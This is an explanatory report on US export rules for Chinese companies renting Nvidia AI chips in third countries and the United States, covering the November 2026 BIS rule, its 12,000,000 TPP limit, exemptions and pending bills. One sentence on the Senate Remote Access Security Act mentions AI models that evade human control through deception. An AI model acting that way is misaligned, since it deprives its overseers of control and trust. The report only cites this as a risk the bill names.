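Datasection's first contract works out at about $18,000 a month for a server with eight B200s, or $3.09 per chip per hour. In May 2025 Highreso, another Japanese operator, advertised B200 servers at about $16,500 a month on a three-year contract, or $18,900 month to month. Datasection's customer was paying about 9% more than Highreso's list price for the same term, even though an order for 625 servers would normally earn a discount. NowNaw may add its own margin on top. The contract may include services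 that Highreso's price does not, but the higher price would also make sense if few operators could supply so many chips to a Chinese company.

Renting also appears to cost more than owning over a few years. In May 2026 Datasection agreed to pay $325 million for the 5,080 B300 chips for its Japanese site, according to w.media. At the original rent, the customer would pay that much in about two years and five months. The rent also covers electricity, the building, staff and financing, so the operator's profit is smaller than this comparison suggests. The customer avoids a large initial payment, which helps a company with a limited budget.

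Renting still exposes the customer to the risk that the chips will lose value. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new computing capacity on contracts of five to seven years, and Nvidia releases new generations of chips far more often than that. Datasection's contract is shorter, but it protects the customer less than it seems to because Datasection holds the option to extend it. Datasection can keep the customer at the old price for two more years if rents fall, or look for another tenant if they rise.

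Many Chinese companies have little hope of getting a licence to buy Blackwell chips, so the comparison with owning matters little to them. Their realistic alternatives to renting are Chinese chips or a limited supply of H200s, and a 9% premium over owning is a small price to pay for using Blackwells instead.

### Priority, data and the risk of being cut off

A company that rents chips, unlike one that owns them, may have to share them, wait in a queue and accept the operator's schedule and software. People in the industry told the Journal that renting Blackwell chips had been costly and awkward. Large customers can avoid some of these problems by negotiating. Datasection's customer reserved a whole cluster and obtained newer chips, but the data centre still did not open on time.

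Private data may not leave China, so a developer that trains its base model in Malaysia has to do any further training on Chinese users' data in China, as Tom's Hardware notes. Once the model is back in China, it can run on chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, so the developer needs the foreign cluster mainly for the most demanding stage of the work. The developer also has to trust the foreign operator with its code and model weights. Tan thinks Chinese companies prefer third countries to the United States partly because American intelligence agencies have more power to collect information inside the United States.

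The most serious weakness of renting is that the US government or Nvidia can pressure the operator to end the service. A Malaysian operator that needs more Nvidia chips next year is easier for them to pressure than the owner of a server in Shenzhen. In early November 2026, before the new rule, Nvidia was reportedly telling operators to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). About nine-tenths of Datasection's revenue in the year to March 2026 came through NowNaw. If the customer behind NowNaw is Tencent, Datasection would fall far short of that threshold.

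After the rule took effect, some sellers told operators that they would supply no chips if any capacity went to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). This condition is stricter than the rule, which applies only above a certain amount of computing power. Sellers may find it safer to exclude all Chinese tenants than to measure each tenant's share, and an operator has little reason to risk its chip supply for one small Chinese customer.

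SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or operators had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Alibaba said on 19 November that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and that it was still assessing the effects, according to Chan's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), written for the Associated Press. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expected the loss of remote access to hurt China's AI industry in the short term but speed up the development of Chinese alternatives, according to ServerNews' *Tencent* (2026). By SemiAnalysis's reading, operators with leases above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off their Chinese customers, even if their contracts run longer.

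## The licence now required for data centres that serve Chinese companies

Section 744.24 of the EAR, the central part of the November 2026 rule, sets the limit on those leases at 12,000,000 TPP, roughly the power of 333 B200 chips. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than that. "Chinese" here means companies that meet the headquarters test. The section treats customers from Macau and the other countries in Group D:5, such as Iran, in the same way.

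Renting a chip is still not an export. BIS attached the licence requirement to the hardware, although AIAIAI.FYI describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. In the Jakarta example, the Shanghai company doesn't apply for anything. The server maker needs a licence to ship the servers, or the Indonesian company needs one if it already has them and wants to use them to serve the Shanghai company. Because the requirement applies to hardware, BIS could restrict rentals without waiting for the Remote Access Security Act, which was still before the Senate.

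### What triggers the requirement

Japan is not one of the five countries for which the same rule created a separate licence requirement, so a delivery there shows how the section works. Suppose a data-centre company in Tokyo orders 1,000 B200s from a Taiwanese server maker and plans to rent them all to an AI developer in Hangzhou. Until November 2026 the server maker could normally fill the order without a licence, provided it knew of no military or weapons use.

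The section covers the servers because their chips fall under the control entries. It also covers the associated software and technology, according to Morrison Foerster. The requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on where the data centre is. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in embargoed countries, but the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote "wherever located".

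The server maker needs a licence only if it has knowledge of the planned use at the time of the transaction. If the Tokyo company has named its tenant, the server maker knows the planned use. If it has not, the server maker can't simply avoid asking, because deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in China owns or controls part of them, even through other companies.

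That check is wider than the licence requirement. A Singaporean company with several Chinese shareholders does not meet the headquarters test if it has no parent company in China. But a seller still has to look into the shareholders, partly because this may reveal a Chinese parent that the customer did not mention.

The section covers direct and indirect access, and computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company. This wording matters because few of the known rentals are simple contracts between an operator and a company in China. Alibaba reportedly rents through a Singaporean company it owns, which meets the headquarters test through its parent. Datasection's contract is with NowNaw, a small Tokyo company. If the cloud provider behind NowNaw is Tencent, Datasection is probably giving a Chinese company indirect access, even though its customer is Japanese. The word "for" also seems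 to cover an operator that trains a model itself and delivers the result to a client in China.

Under section 744.24, the server maker would need a licence even if the Hangzhou developer were building a homework assistant or only wanted to run a finished model. The May 2025 policy statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was narrower, limited to military uses and to training. BIS explains the section's wider scope by saying that this much computing power can train or run advanced models, which could then support cyber-espionage, weapons development or disinformation.

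### Servers that are already abroad

The BIS licence requirement also covers chips that a data centre originally bought for another customer. Suppose the Tokyo company buys its 1,000 B200s for a Japanese carmaker, which cancels the lease a year later. The company needs a licence before it offers the chips to the Hangzhou developer, because the change of use counts as an in-country transfer.

The owner or operator of the data centre, or whoever else makes the transfer, must obtain the licence. Morrison Foerster add that this applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale. A company that buys the Tokyo data centre in 2028 would therefore also be bound by the restriction. Without this provision, an operator could have bought chips for a local customer and replaced that customer with a Chinese company after delivery.

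An operator also cannot avoid section 744.24 by showing that little of a server is American. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product normally falls outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, usually no more than 25%. The rule does not apply when anyone in the supply chain knows that the product is going to a use restricted by section 744.24. A covered chip then stays under US control even after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made machine. This exception matters fairly little for Nvidia's chips, because they make up most of an AI server's value and the foreign direct product rule already covers them.

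BIS reviews applications case by case, with no presumption of denial, so renting is easier to license than owning. BIS would start from a presumption of denial if the Hangzhou developer asked to buy the same B200s for its own subsidiary in Tokyo, but not if a Japanese company bought them and rented them to the developer, even though the developer could train the same model either way. One reason may be that an independent operator can cut off a tenant, and the US government can put pressure on the operator.

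### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

An operator can work out the number of chips by dividing 12,000,000 by the TPP of each one. Nvidia's data sheets list the same 8-bit speed for the H100 and H200, so the two have the same TPP. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. The GB200, a version of the B200 that Nvidia sells in racks of 72, runs slightly faster, so its TPP is about 40,000 per chip, or 2,880,000 per rack.

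| Hardware | TPP | Most that fit within 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,403 chips |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 chips |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 chips |
| GB200 rack | 2,880,000 | 4 racks, or 288 chips |

Most H100s and B200s come in servers of eight, so the practical limit is 94 servers of H100s or 41 of B200s. A cluster of 333 B200s uses about half a megawatt, a twentieth of the level at which BIS advised sellers in 2025 to take extra care.

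The known deals are far above the limit.

| Rental | Hardware | TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 32 GB200 racks | 92 million | 7.7 |
| Datasection, Japan, as first ordered | 5,000 B200 | 180 million | 15 |
| Datasection, Sydney, as first ordered | 10,000 B200 | 360 million | 30 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia, as planned | 36,000 B200 | 1.3 billion | 108 |

INF would have to give up 28 of its 32 racks to stay within the limit. Each of Datasection's two sites is well over the limit, and together they come to 45 times the limit. That total understates Sydney's share, because the customer there switched to the B300, which has a higher TPP. Tan thought INF's cluster was far too small to train a new frontier model. If he is right, BIS set the limit well below the level at which a tenant could compete with the leading developers.

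By a rough calculation, a tenant with a cluster just under the limit could adapt existing models or train fairly small ones, but could not train a very large one in any reasonable time. A cluster of 12,000,000 TPP can perform at most 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. If a training run achieves 40% of that, the cluster would need about three weeks to perform 10^24 operations and more than five years to perform 10^26, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights.

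BIS set the limit in TPP, so the permitted number of chips falls as each generation gets faster. Nvidia advertises about 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for a Rubin chip running a finished model. If BIS accepts that figure as the chip's peak, each chip has a TPP of 200,000, and a single rack of 72 exceeds the limit. The Chinese developers who were negotiating for Rubin systems in early 2026 would then need their operators to get a licence for even one full rack.

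TPP also measures speed, not the amount of work done. A tenant that uses 800 H100s for a weekend appears to have access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, while one that uses 700 all year does not, even though the second does far more computing. The measure suits long leases of identified chips better than an ordinary cloud service, where customers start and stop machines by the hour.

### Counting customers and sites together

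It is unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. Suppose a data centre in Osaka rents 150 B200s to each of three unrelated Chinese start-ups. Each start-up has 5,400,000 TPP, less than half the limit, but together they have 16,200,000.

The Bureau of Industry and Security uses both the singular and the plural. Where it introduces the control, it refers to computing power provided to "an entity" headquartered in a restricted country, which suggests counting each customer separately. In its summary, and in the passage on later changes of use, it refers to "companies". Among the law firms, Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses the singular, and Morrison Foerster use the plural. The difference doesn't prove much, because lawyers often read the singular as including the plural.

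Counting each customer separately fits BIS's stated purpose better. Three start-ups that don't work together can't combine their chips to train one large model, so adding up their shares exaggerates what any of them could do. But counting all customers together is easier to enforce, since an operator would not have to work out which of them belong to the same group. The word "aggregate" in the limit could refer to adding up chips or customers, so it doesn't settle which method applies.

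For now, an operator would be safer counting all its Chinese customers together. In line with this, Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also identifies the limit and the counting method as key subjects for comments to BIS. Sellers who refuse to supply any operator with Chinese tenants don't have to decide how to count them.

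The rule is clearer about how to count sites. The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the limit applied only to single data centres, an operator could put 300 B200s in each of ten neighbouring buildings and run them as one cluster. If a company serves Chinese customers with 200 B200s in Tokyo and 200 in Osaka, each site provides 7,200,000 TPP. If the sites are linked, their combined 14,400,000 TPP is over the limit.

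Large cloud companies routinely balance work and copy data between their sites, so much of a provider's network could count as one data centre. Two independent operators that both use the public internet would not normally count as one. A Chinese company could therefore rent 300 B200s from each of them without either operator exceeding the limit. If it wanted to train one model on all 600, though, it would have to connect the two sites closely, and that connection might make them count as one data centre.

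### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the video, post or product a person sees next. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives online retailers and social media companies as examples of their users, and says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

Chinese internet companies have large foreign businesses that depend on this kind of software. TikTok needs chips near its users to choose videos for them, and Chinese online shops need nearby chips to suggest products. Without the exemption, BIS would have required licences for much of that ordinary commerce, and the effects would have reached the companies' foreign users before they reached military planners.

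ByteDance is the hardest case because it both recommends videos and trains the Doubao models. The exemption depends on what a system does, so owning a social media app doesn't exempt all of ByteDance's systems. If ByteDance rents one cluster for TikTok's recommendations and another for Doubao, the operator can treat them separately. The first needs no licence under section 744.24, but the second needs one if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP.

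The exemption is harder to apply to a shared cluster. Suppose ByteDance used its planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia mostly for recommendations. If the exempt work doesn't count towards the limit, ByteDance could use up to 333 chips, less than 1% of the cluster, for other purposes. If mixed use removes the exemption altogether, even a small training job could bring the whole cluster under the licence requirement. An operator could avoid the problem by reserving separate machines for each purpose.

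The operator also has to know what kind of work the customer is doing, and the same B200 can rank videos in the morning and train a chatbot at night. A written promise from the customer may not be enough if the operator has reason to doubt it. The operator could ask for reports on how the customer uses the machines, but large customers may not want to reveal how their most valuable software works.

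The line between the two kinds of system is also becoming less clear. Companies now use large language models to understand videos and product descriptions, and feed the results into their recommendations. Training such a model looks much like training a chatbot, even if a shop only uses it to recommend shoes. The case for the exemption is stronger when the model's use is narrower, so a company would have a weak claim if it trained a general model and listed recommendation as one of its many uses.

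### Ninety days for existing operators

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit before 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that, an operator that continues without one may "face future export restrictions". The 90-day period appears to apply to Indosat, INF's landlord, because its 32 racks were in place more than a year before the rule.

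The operator must have the licence by the deadline, not just have applied for it. The EAR give officials up to 90 days to decide an application or pass it to the President, so even an operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting when the deadline arrives. A prudent operator will plan to cut its Chinese tenants down to the limit in February whether or not it has applied.

BIS gave the 90 days only to data centres that were already providing the service, so new business is not covered. Johnson writes that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales also have 90 days to obtain licences, but a seller with an unshipped order needs a licence before shipping it. Shipments already on their way on 19 November have a shorter, conditional grace period, which ends on 21 December according to AIAIAI.FYI. Aolani's plan for ByteDance could therefore fall under two timetables. Aolani may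 continue any existing service above the limit until February, but it gets no extra time for Blackwell servers that had not left the factory.

BIS's threat is unusual because it warns operators without a licence of restrictions on what they can receive in future, but doesn't say they would be violating the EAR. A likely reason is that when a tenant keeps using the same chips, nothing moves or changes, so it is hard to identify an export, reexport or transfer that needs a licence. The restrictions probably include being put on the Entity List and temporary bans on receiving exports, both of which BIS threatens elsewhere in the rule for foreign persons involved in evasion. Either would be a severe penalty for a company that needs to replace its chips every few years.

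An operator whose Chinese customers only run recommender systems probably doesn't need to meet the deadline. In the preamble, BIS states the exemption immediately after the 90-day requirement and introduces it with "However", so the exemption most naturally reads as covering existing services too. But Morrison Foerster treats the relationship between the two provisions as needing separate discussion, so operators may want to confirm this reading with BIS before relying on it.

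Companies began to react before the rule took effect. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported on 17 November that Nvidia had warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. By early December, banks had put loans for affected projects on hold, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of SemiAnalysis's research. SemiAnalysis's own article, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), describes suppliers and capital markets as "putting the brakes on anything related to China". These decisions affect tenants sooner than BIS's licensing does, and an operator that gets a licence in January still needs willing chip suppliers and lenders.

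### Were the earlier rentals legal?

The rule's claims that Morrison Foerster call contestable are about data centres that had already served Chinese companies remotely. Whether the companies behind the INF, Tencent and ByteDance rentals broke the law could depend on whether BIS is right about these claims.

One passage in the preamble suggests how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could argue that some of them needed a licence. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and describes the existing requirement as covering chips exported "for entities headquartered in" China and other restricted countries. "For" is broader than "to". If a supplier finds a Chinese tenant first and then sells the servers to an operator to fill that tenant's order, BIS could argue that the supplier exported them for the tenant, even if the invoice named the operator. INF's case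 is close to this, because Aivres had lined up INF before Indosat bought the racks.

In reply, the lawyers first cite BIS's own advisory opinions. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes from them that US export controls did not previously stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips themselves would have required a licence. BIS left the opinions in place while the rental business grew openly.

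The other evidence mostly supports the lawyers. The military and weapons condition in BIS's May 2025 statement would have been pointless if every shipment to a cloud provider with Chinese customers already needed a licence. BIS also had little reason to create a new requirement, set a limit and allow existing operators 90 days if the old rules already prohibited the business.

BIS would have a stronger case if a Chinese tenant paid for the servers and controlled them so fully that officials could call it the real recipient under the headquarters test. This argument depends on the facts of each deal, such as who was paying for Aolani's servers, and doesn't make remote access unlawful in general.

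The dispute matters even to companies that had no part in the original sale. The EAR prohibit anyone from selling, financing, servicing or using an item when they know that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it. If BIS decided that a cluster had reached Malaysia unlawfully, the bank that lent against it and the engineers who maintain it could also be at risk. This uncertainty may explain some of the lenders' caution, though a bank has a simpler reason to hesitate when its borrower may lose its largest tenant in February.

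### Who wrote the rule, and how it could change

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but said in its press release that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

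The rule has the same legal force whoever wrote it, because it amends BIS's regulations in BIS's name. But BIS's licensing officers now have to interpret a text that other people wrote, and it leaves open some central questions, such as how to count customers, that an experienced export-control lawyer would expect it to answer. The authorship also suggests the White House cared a good deal about the result, so BIS may have less freedom to soften the rule on its own.

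The 132-page rule took effect without the usual public comment period. BIS could skip that step because it issued an "interim final rule" under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The American Action Forum, a think tank that Johnson cites, notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. Companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing operators must have their licences. BIS may then amend the rule, but its requirements apply in the meantime.

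Companies have good reason to ask for clearer wording on the limit, linked data centres and recommender systems, because a change to any of these could decide whether a particular cluster needs a licence. Congress may also act before the wording changes. Nanos and colleagues list the Remote Access Security Act among the pending bills, and it would give BIS a firmer legal basis for controlling rentals as well as hardware.

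### What needs no licence under the section

A Chinese company can still rent advanced chips abroad if the data centre's operator stays within the limit. For example, a Chinese start-up can train or run a model on 200 B200s in Tokyo without anyone applying for a licence under section 744.24, as long as the operator's other Chinese customers don't take the total above 12,000,000 TPP. The operator must still comply with the older rules on weapons and military intelligence. In Malaysia, Indonesia and the other three named countries, an operator may need a licence to import new servers even if it has no Chinese customers. Small tenants there will therefore depend mostly on chips that have already arrived or that BIS has licensed.

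The limit restricts training models more than running them. A training run needs many chips working together, usually on one site. A company that runs a chatbot can divide its users among several unconnected data centres, because one user's question doesn't depend on another's. This may be why SemiAnalysis, as AIAIAI.FYI reports, expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and run their finished models abroad. Each data centre operator would still have to stay below the limit, so a very popular service would need many operators.

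BIS has tightened its controls on the chips that Chinese developers use, but a company can still take home a model that it trained lawfully abroad. This is because BIS removed the unenforced control on model weights when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

Recommender systems remain exempt at any size, as do chips outside the control entries, although these chips are now of limited use for training large models. Nvidia's T4, released in 2018 and still common in cloud data centres, has a TPP of about 1,040, well below the lowest level at which 3A090 applies. A Chinese company could rent 20,000 T4s in one building without triggering section 744.24. Their nominal power would equal that of about 580 B200s, but the company would have to split a single job across 20,000 small chips with 16 gigabytes of memory each, so 333 B200s would be more useful for almost any large model.

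## Renting from cloud companies inside the United States

A Chinese company that wants to use more than 333 B200s without anyone applying for a licence can try to rent them in the United States. If Nvidia sells a server to a cloud company in Virginia and the server stays there, there is no export for BIS to refuse or attach conditions to.

### A server that never leaves the country

BIS can regulate a rental in Tokyo because someone had to export or reexport the chips to Japan. Chips in a Virginia server may also have crossed a border, since TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but bringing them into the United States is an import, not an export, reexport or in-country transfer. BIS's advisory opinions treat the rental itself as a service outside the export regulations.

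The same reasoning also applies to purchases. According to Tan, sales to companies operating in the United States are not exports, even if the buyer is a subsidiary of a foreign company. A Chinese company's subsidiary would need a licence to buy Blackwell servers for a site in Malaysia, because its parent is headquartered in China, but on Tan's account it could buy them for a site in Texas without one. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes building campuses through subsidiaries as one way for Chinese companies to use chips in the United States, alongside ordinary cloud rental.

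An American cloud company's data centre abroad gets no such freedom, because someone has to export the chips to it.

| Data centre | Did anyone export the chips? | Licence needed to give Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP? |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company, Virginia | No | No |
| Chinese company's subsidiary, Texas | No | No |
| American cloud company, Tokyo | Yes | Yes |
| American cloud company, Malaysia | Yes | Yes |

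American ownership makes it easier to bring advanced chips into Malaysia. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send any there, but the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The exemption doesn't let these companies rent the chips to Chinese customers above the limit.

BIS still has a few powers over cloud companies inside the United States, because its older restrictions on supporting weapons or military-intelligence work and on sending customers controlled software apply there too. These restrictions don't stop an American cloud company from renting 10,000 B200s to a Chinese company that trains a commercial chatbot.

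### Whether the November 2026 rule applies on American soil

The licence requirement applies to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and a sale from California to Virginia is none of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security did write that the requirement covers chips for data centres "wherever located", which on its own would include Virginia, but that phrase only describes the data centre. Elsewhere the bureau refers to "overseas" and "foreign" data centres, and its press release describes the target as data centres in third countries.

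The 90-day deadline for existing operators is harder to reconcile with this reading. BIS applied it to "any data center" that already serves Chinese companies above the limit and left out the word "overseas", so read literally, it covers American sites too. But the operator of an American site would have no export to describe in an application, and a threat of "future export restrictions" would matter little to a company that buys its chips domestically. Rogelberg reports that the rule does not restrict foreign access to American data centers, and the structure of the text supports that.

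American cloud companies with sites abroad should be more careful, because the limit also applies across "linked data centres". Suppose a company serves a Chinese customer with 300 B200s in Virginia and wants to send 100 more to Tokyo for the same customer. If the two sites share work and data closely enough to count as linked, their combined total is 14,400,000 TPP, and the shipment to Tokyo might need a licence even though neither site exceeds the limit alone. Morrison Foerster's description of linked data centres contains no exception for American ones, so this reading is possible, but BIS has not settled it.

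In May 2026, Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to consider American ones. Six months later, BIS imposed such a restriction. It is too early to tell whether customers are moving, and most of what is known about Chinese use of American data centres concerns the period before the rule.

### What is known about Chinese customers

The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative founded by Konstantin Pilz, estimates that data centres in the United States provide about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. According to Rogelberg, the initiative thinks that most of this share is ByteDance, renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026. This is the best available estimate of ByteDance's rentals, but it ranges from 10,000 to 200,000.

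If the chips are counted as B200s, even the low end would be 30 times the limit that now applies abroad. The central estimate would be 180 times that limit and well above the 36,000 chips in ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster.

Rogelberg cautions that some of those chips may not supply Chinese AI laboratories, because ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business, and an app with so many American users needs computing power near them. The estimate covers ByteDance's total use, so it can't show how much goes to training Doubao.

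Rogelberg also reports a SemiAnalysis forecast that Chinese investment in the use of American data centres will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with 60,000 chips, which would cost about $1.6 billion a year to rent at the $3.09 an hour that Datasection's customer agreed to pay for a B200. Even 200,000 would cost only $5.4 billion. The forecast may include hardware, buildings or several years of rent, so it isn't a suitable check on the estimate for ByteDance.

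*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates how much capacity is available to rent. It starts with about 20 million H100-equivalents, a measure that expresses different chips as a number of H100s. Removing chips sold to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services leaves about 16 million, and removing those set aside for the leading American AI laboratories leaves about 11 million. By TPP, 60,000 B200s equal about 136,000 H100s, or just over 1% of those 11 million. There would be enough supply for a rental of this size, and nobody could detect one from supply figures.

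Reports about particular cloud companies are older and less precise. The Information, an American technology news site, reported that Google and Microsoft were offering Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, including AI start-ups, in data centres outside China. It also described many smaller cloud companies, some of them American, that would take Chinese customers. In June 2024 the same site reported that ByteDance was renting advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States. The Oracle report is more useful here because it names a customer, a supplier and a country, whereas data centres "outside China" could be in the United States or somewhere else, such as Singapore.

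The evidence on state-linked Chinese bodies has the same weakness. Tan counts at least eleven that have sought restricted American technology through the cloud, but says those services were in third countries. *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services* reports that Shenzhen University used an intermediary, Yunda Technology, to get an Amazon cloud account with access to A100 and H100 chips, and spent about $28,000 on it. It also reports that Zhejiang Lab, which was developing a language model called GeoGPT, considered spending about $25,800 on Amazon's service but didn't go ahead.

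These sums are small, since $28,000 at Datasection's price would rent one server of eight chips for about seven weeks. The cases are evidence that a Chinese public university could get access to an American company's chips through a middleman, but they are not evidence of large-scale training. The chips may not have been in the United States, because Amazon has data centres in many countries.

Tan thinks that Chinese companies probably do rent in the United States, but that much less is known about this than about their renting in Southeast Asia. They probably prefer Southeast Asia because they fear surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what their customers run, but they have the technical ability to do it. A developer that keeps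 its training code and unfinished models on an American server therefore risks exposing them.

This explanation is an inference, since no Chinese company has publicly given this reason. If the estimate for ByteDance is roughly right, the largest customer rents in the United States despite the fear. ByteDance may worry less about TikTok's recommendations to Americans than about a new model it wants to keep secret.

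### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

The US government can't easily regulate these rentals if cloud companies don't know who their customers are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers of cloud infrastructure verify the identities of their foreign customers, including the people who ultimately own an account. Their foreign resellers would have had to do the same, which might have exposed purchases like Shenzhen University's. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

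The department based the proposal on emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks rather than export control law, so it could apply without an export. A Chinese company could have given its name and continued renting, unless the department used a further power in the proposal to restrict accounts held by particular people or from particular countries.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, the 2023 order on AI that called for the training reports. The other, on customer identification, dated from his first term. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule. In June 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, was still describing identity checks as something new legislation would introduce.

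### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered the more direct solution of giving BIS power over remote access itself. The House passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The House used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

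The House bill defines remote access broadly. The Congressional Research Service summary on CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act* page describes it as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection, such as the internet. According to BillTrack50's summary, the user must be in a different place from the item, and the access must pose a serious risk to national security. The definition in that summary also covers reckless and negligent access, so a customer could meet it without intending to do anything wrong.

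Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced their own version on 17 December 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is narrower, and its definition has four main conditions:

- The item must be on the Commerce Control List, the numbered list that includes 3A090 and 4A090.
- The user must be a "foreign person of concern". This includes any company located or headquartered in China, or with its ultimate parent there.
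- The user must reach the item through a cloud infrastructure service, from outside the United States and from somewhere other than where the item is.
- The Secretary of Commerce must determine that the use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

The bill's examples of a serious risk include training a model that makes it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, carries out offensive cyber operations, or evades human control through deception. The examples also include spyware and some other forms of surveillance. The list is not exhaustive, but the Secretary would still have to find a serious risk, which Section 744.24 does not require.

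The bill's condition on location requires the user to be outside the United States. An engineer in Beijing who trains a model on a server in Virginia would meet it, so the bill would cover chips that nobody had exported. A ByteDance employee who used the same server from an office in California would not meet it. The bill refers to cloud infrastructure, which means services that rent out basic computing resources on which customers run their own software. This probably excludes a customer who only uses someone else's finished chatbot.

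Neither bill would immediately end these rentals. The Senate bill would let BIS regulate remote access and apply the existing penalties to violations, but BIS would first have to write a rule. The Commerce Department would have to keep Congress informed of planned rules, including their likely effect on American cloud companies. BIS's authority to regulate remote access would expire after ten years.

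Senator Dave McCormick, the bill's lead sponsor, argued for it by saying that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model remotely (McCormick's office, 2025). The November 2026 rule has since shown that this claim was too broad for foreign data centres. It still holds for data centres in the United States, where the bill would change the most.

Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee, and neither has passed the Senate. The referral is the Senate bill's latest action, according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*. Jensen Huang told the committee on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, as Rogelberg reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to appear before it on 17 December. Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters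 would have to reintroduce them.

Members of Congress often attach stalled measures to the annual defence bill, which passes almost every December. By early December there was no clear sign that the Remote Access Security Act would be part of it.

### A bill on reporting misuse

American law generally prohibits cloud companies from giving customers' content or records to the government, so a company takes a legal risk if it reports a Chinese customer it suspects of misusing its service. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026. The bill would let companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to Gottheimer's office (*Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, 2026).

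In the same announcement, Moolenaar said the bill would require cloud companies to verify their users' identities, but the office's description of the bill mentions only voluntary reporting. That is much weaker, because a company that never looks into its customers would have nothing to report. The bill also wouldn't make it unlawful to rent chips to ByteDance, so an American cloud company could report a suspicious customer and lawfully keep renting to the others.

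## Buying through overseas subsidiaries

A Chinese company that would rather own chips than rent them can have a subsidiary in another country buy them and keep them there. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, states that the seller needs a licence for such sales everywhere outside the United States. For a year before that, it was unclear whether a subsidiary in Malaysia could buy Blackwell servers without one. The confusion arose because BIS had moved a requirement from one section of the EAR to another.

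### How the headquarters test began and moved

The first chip controls, in October 2022, depended on where a chip was going. A seller needed a licence to send an A100 to Shenzhen, but generally not to send one to a Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Malaysia. The subsidiary could then let its parent's engineers use the chip over the internet.

BIS ended this on 17 November 2023 by adding the headquarters test to section 744.23. Sellers then needed a licence if they knew that advanced chips were going to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country in Group D:5, or to one whose ultimate parent company was headquartered there. The buyer's location made no difference. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing* gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating in another country.

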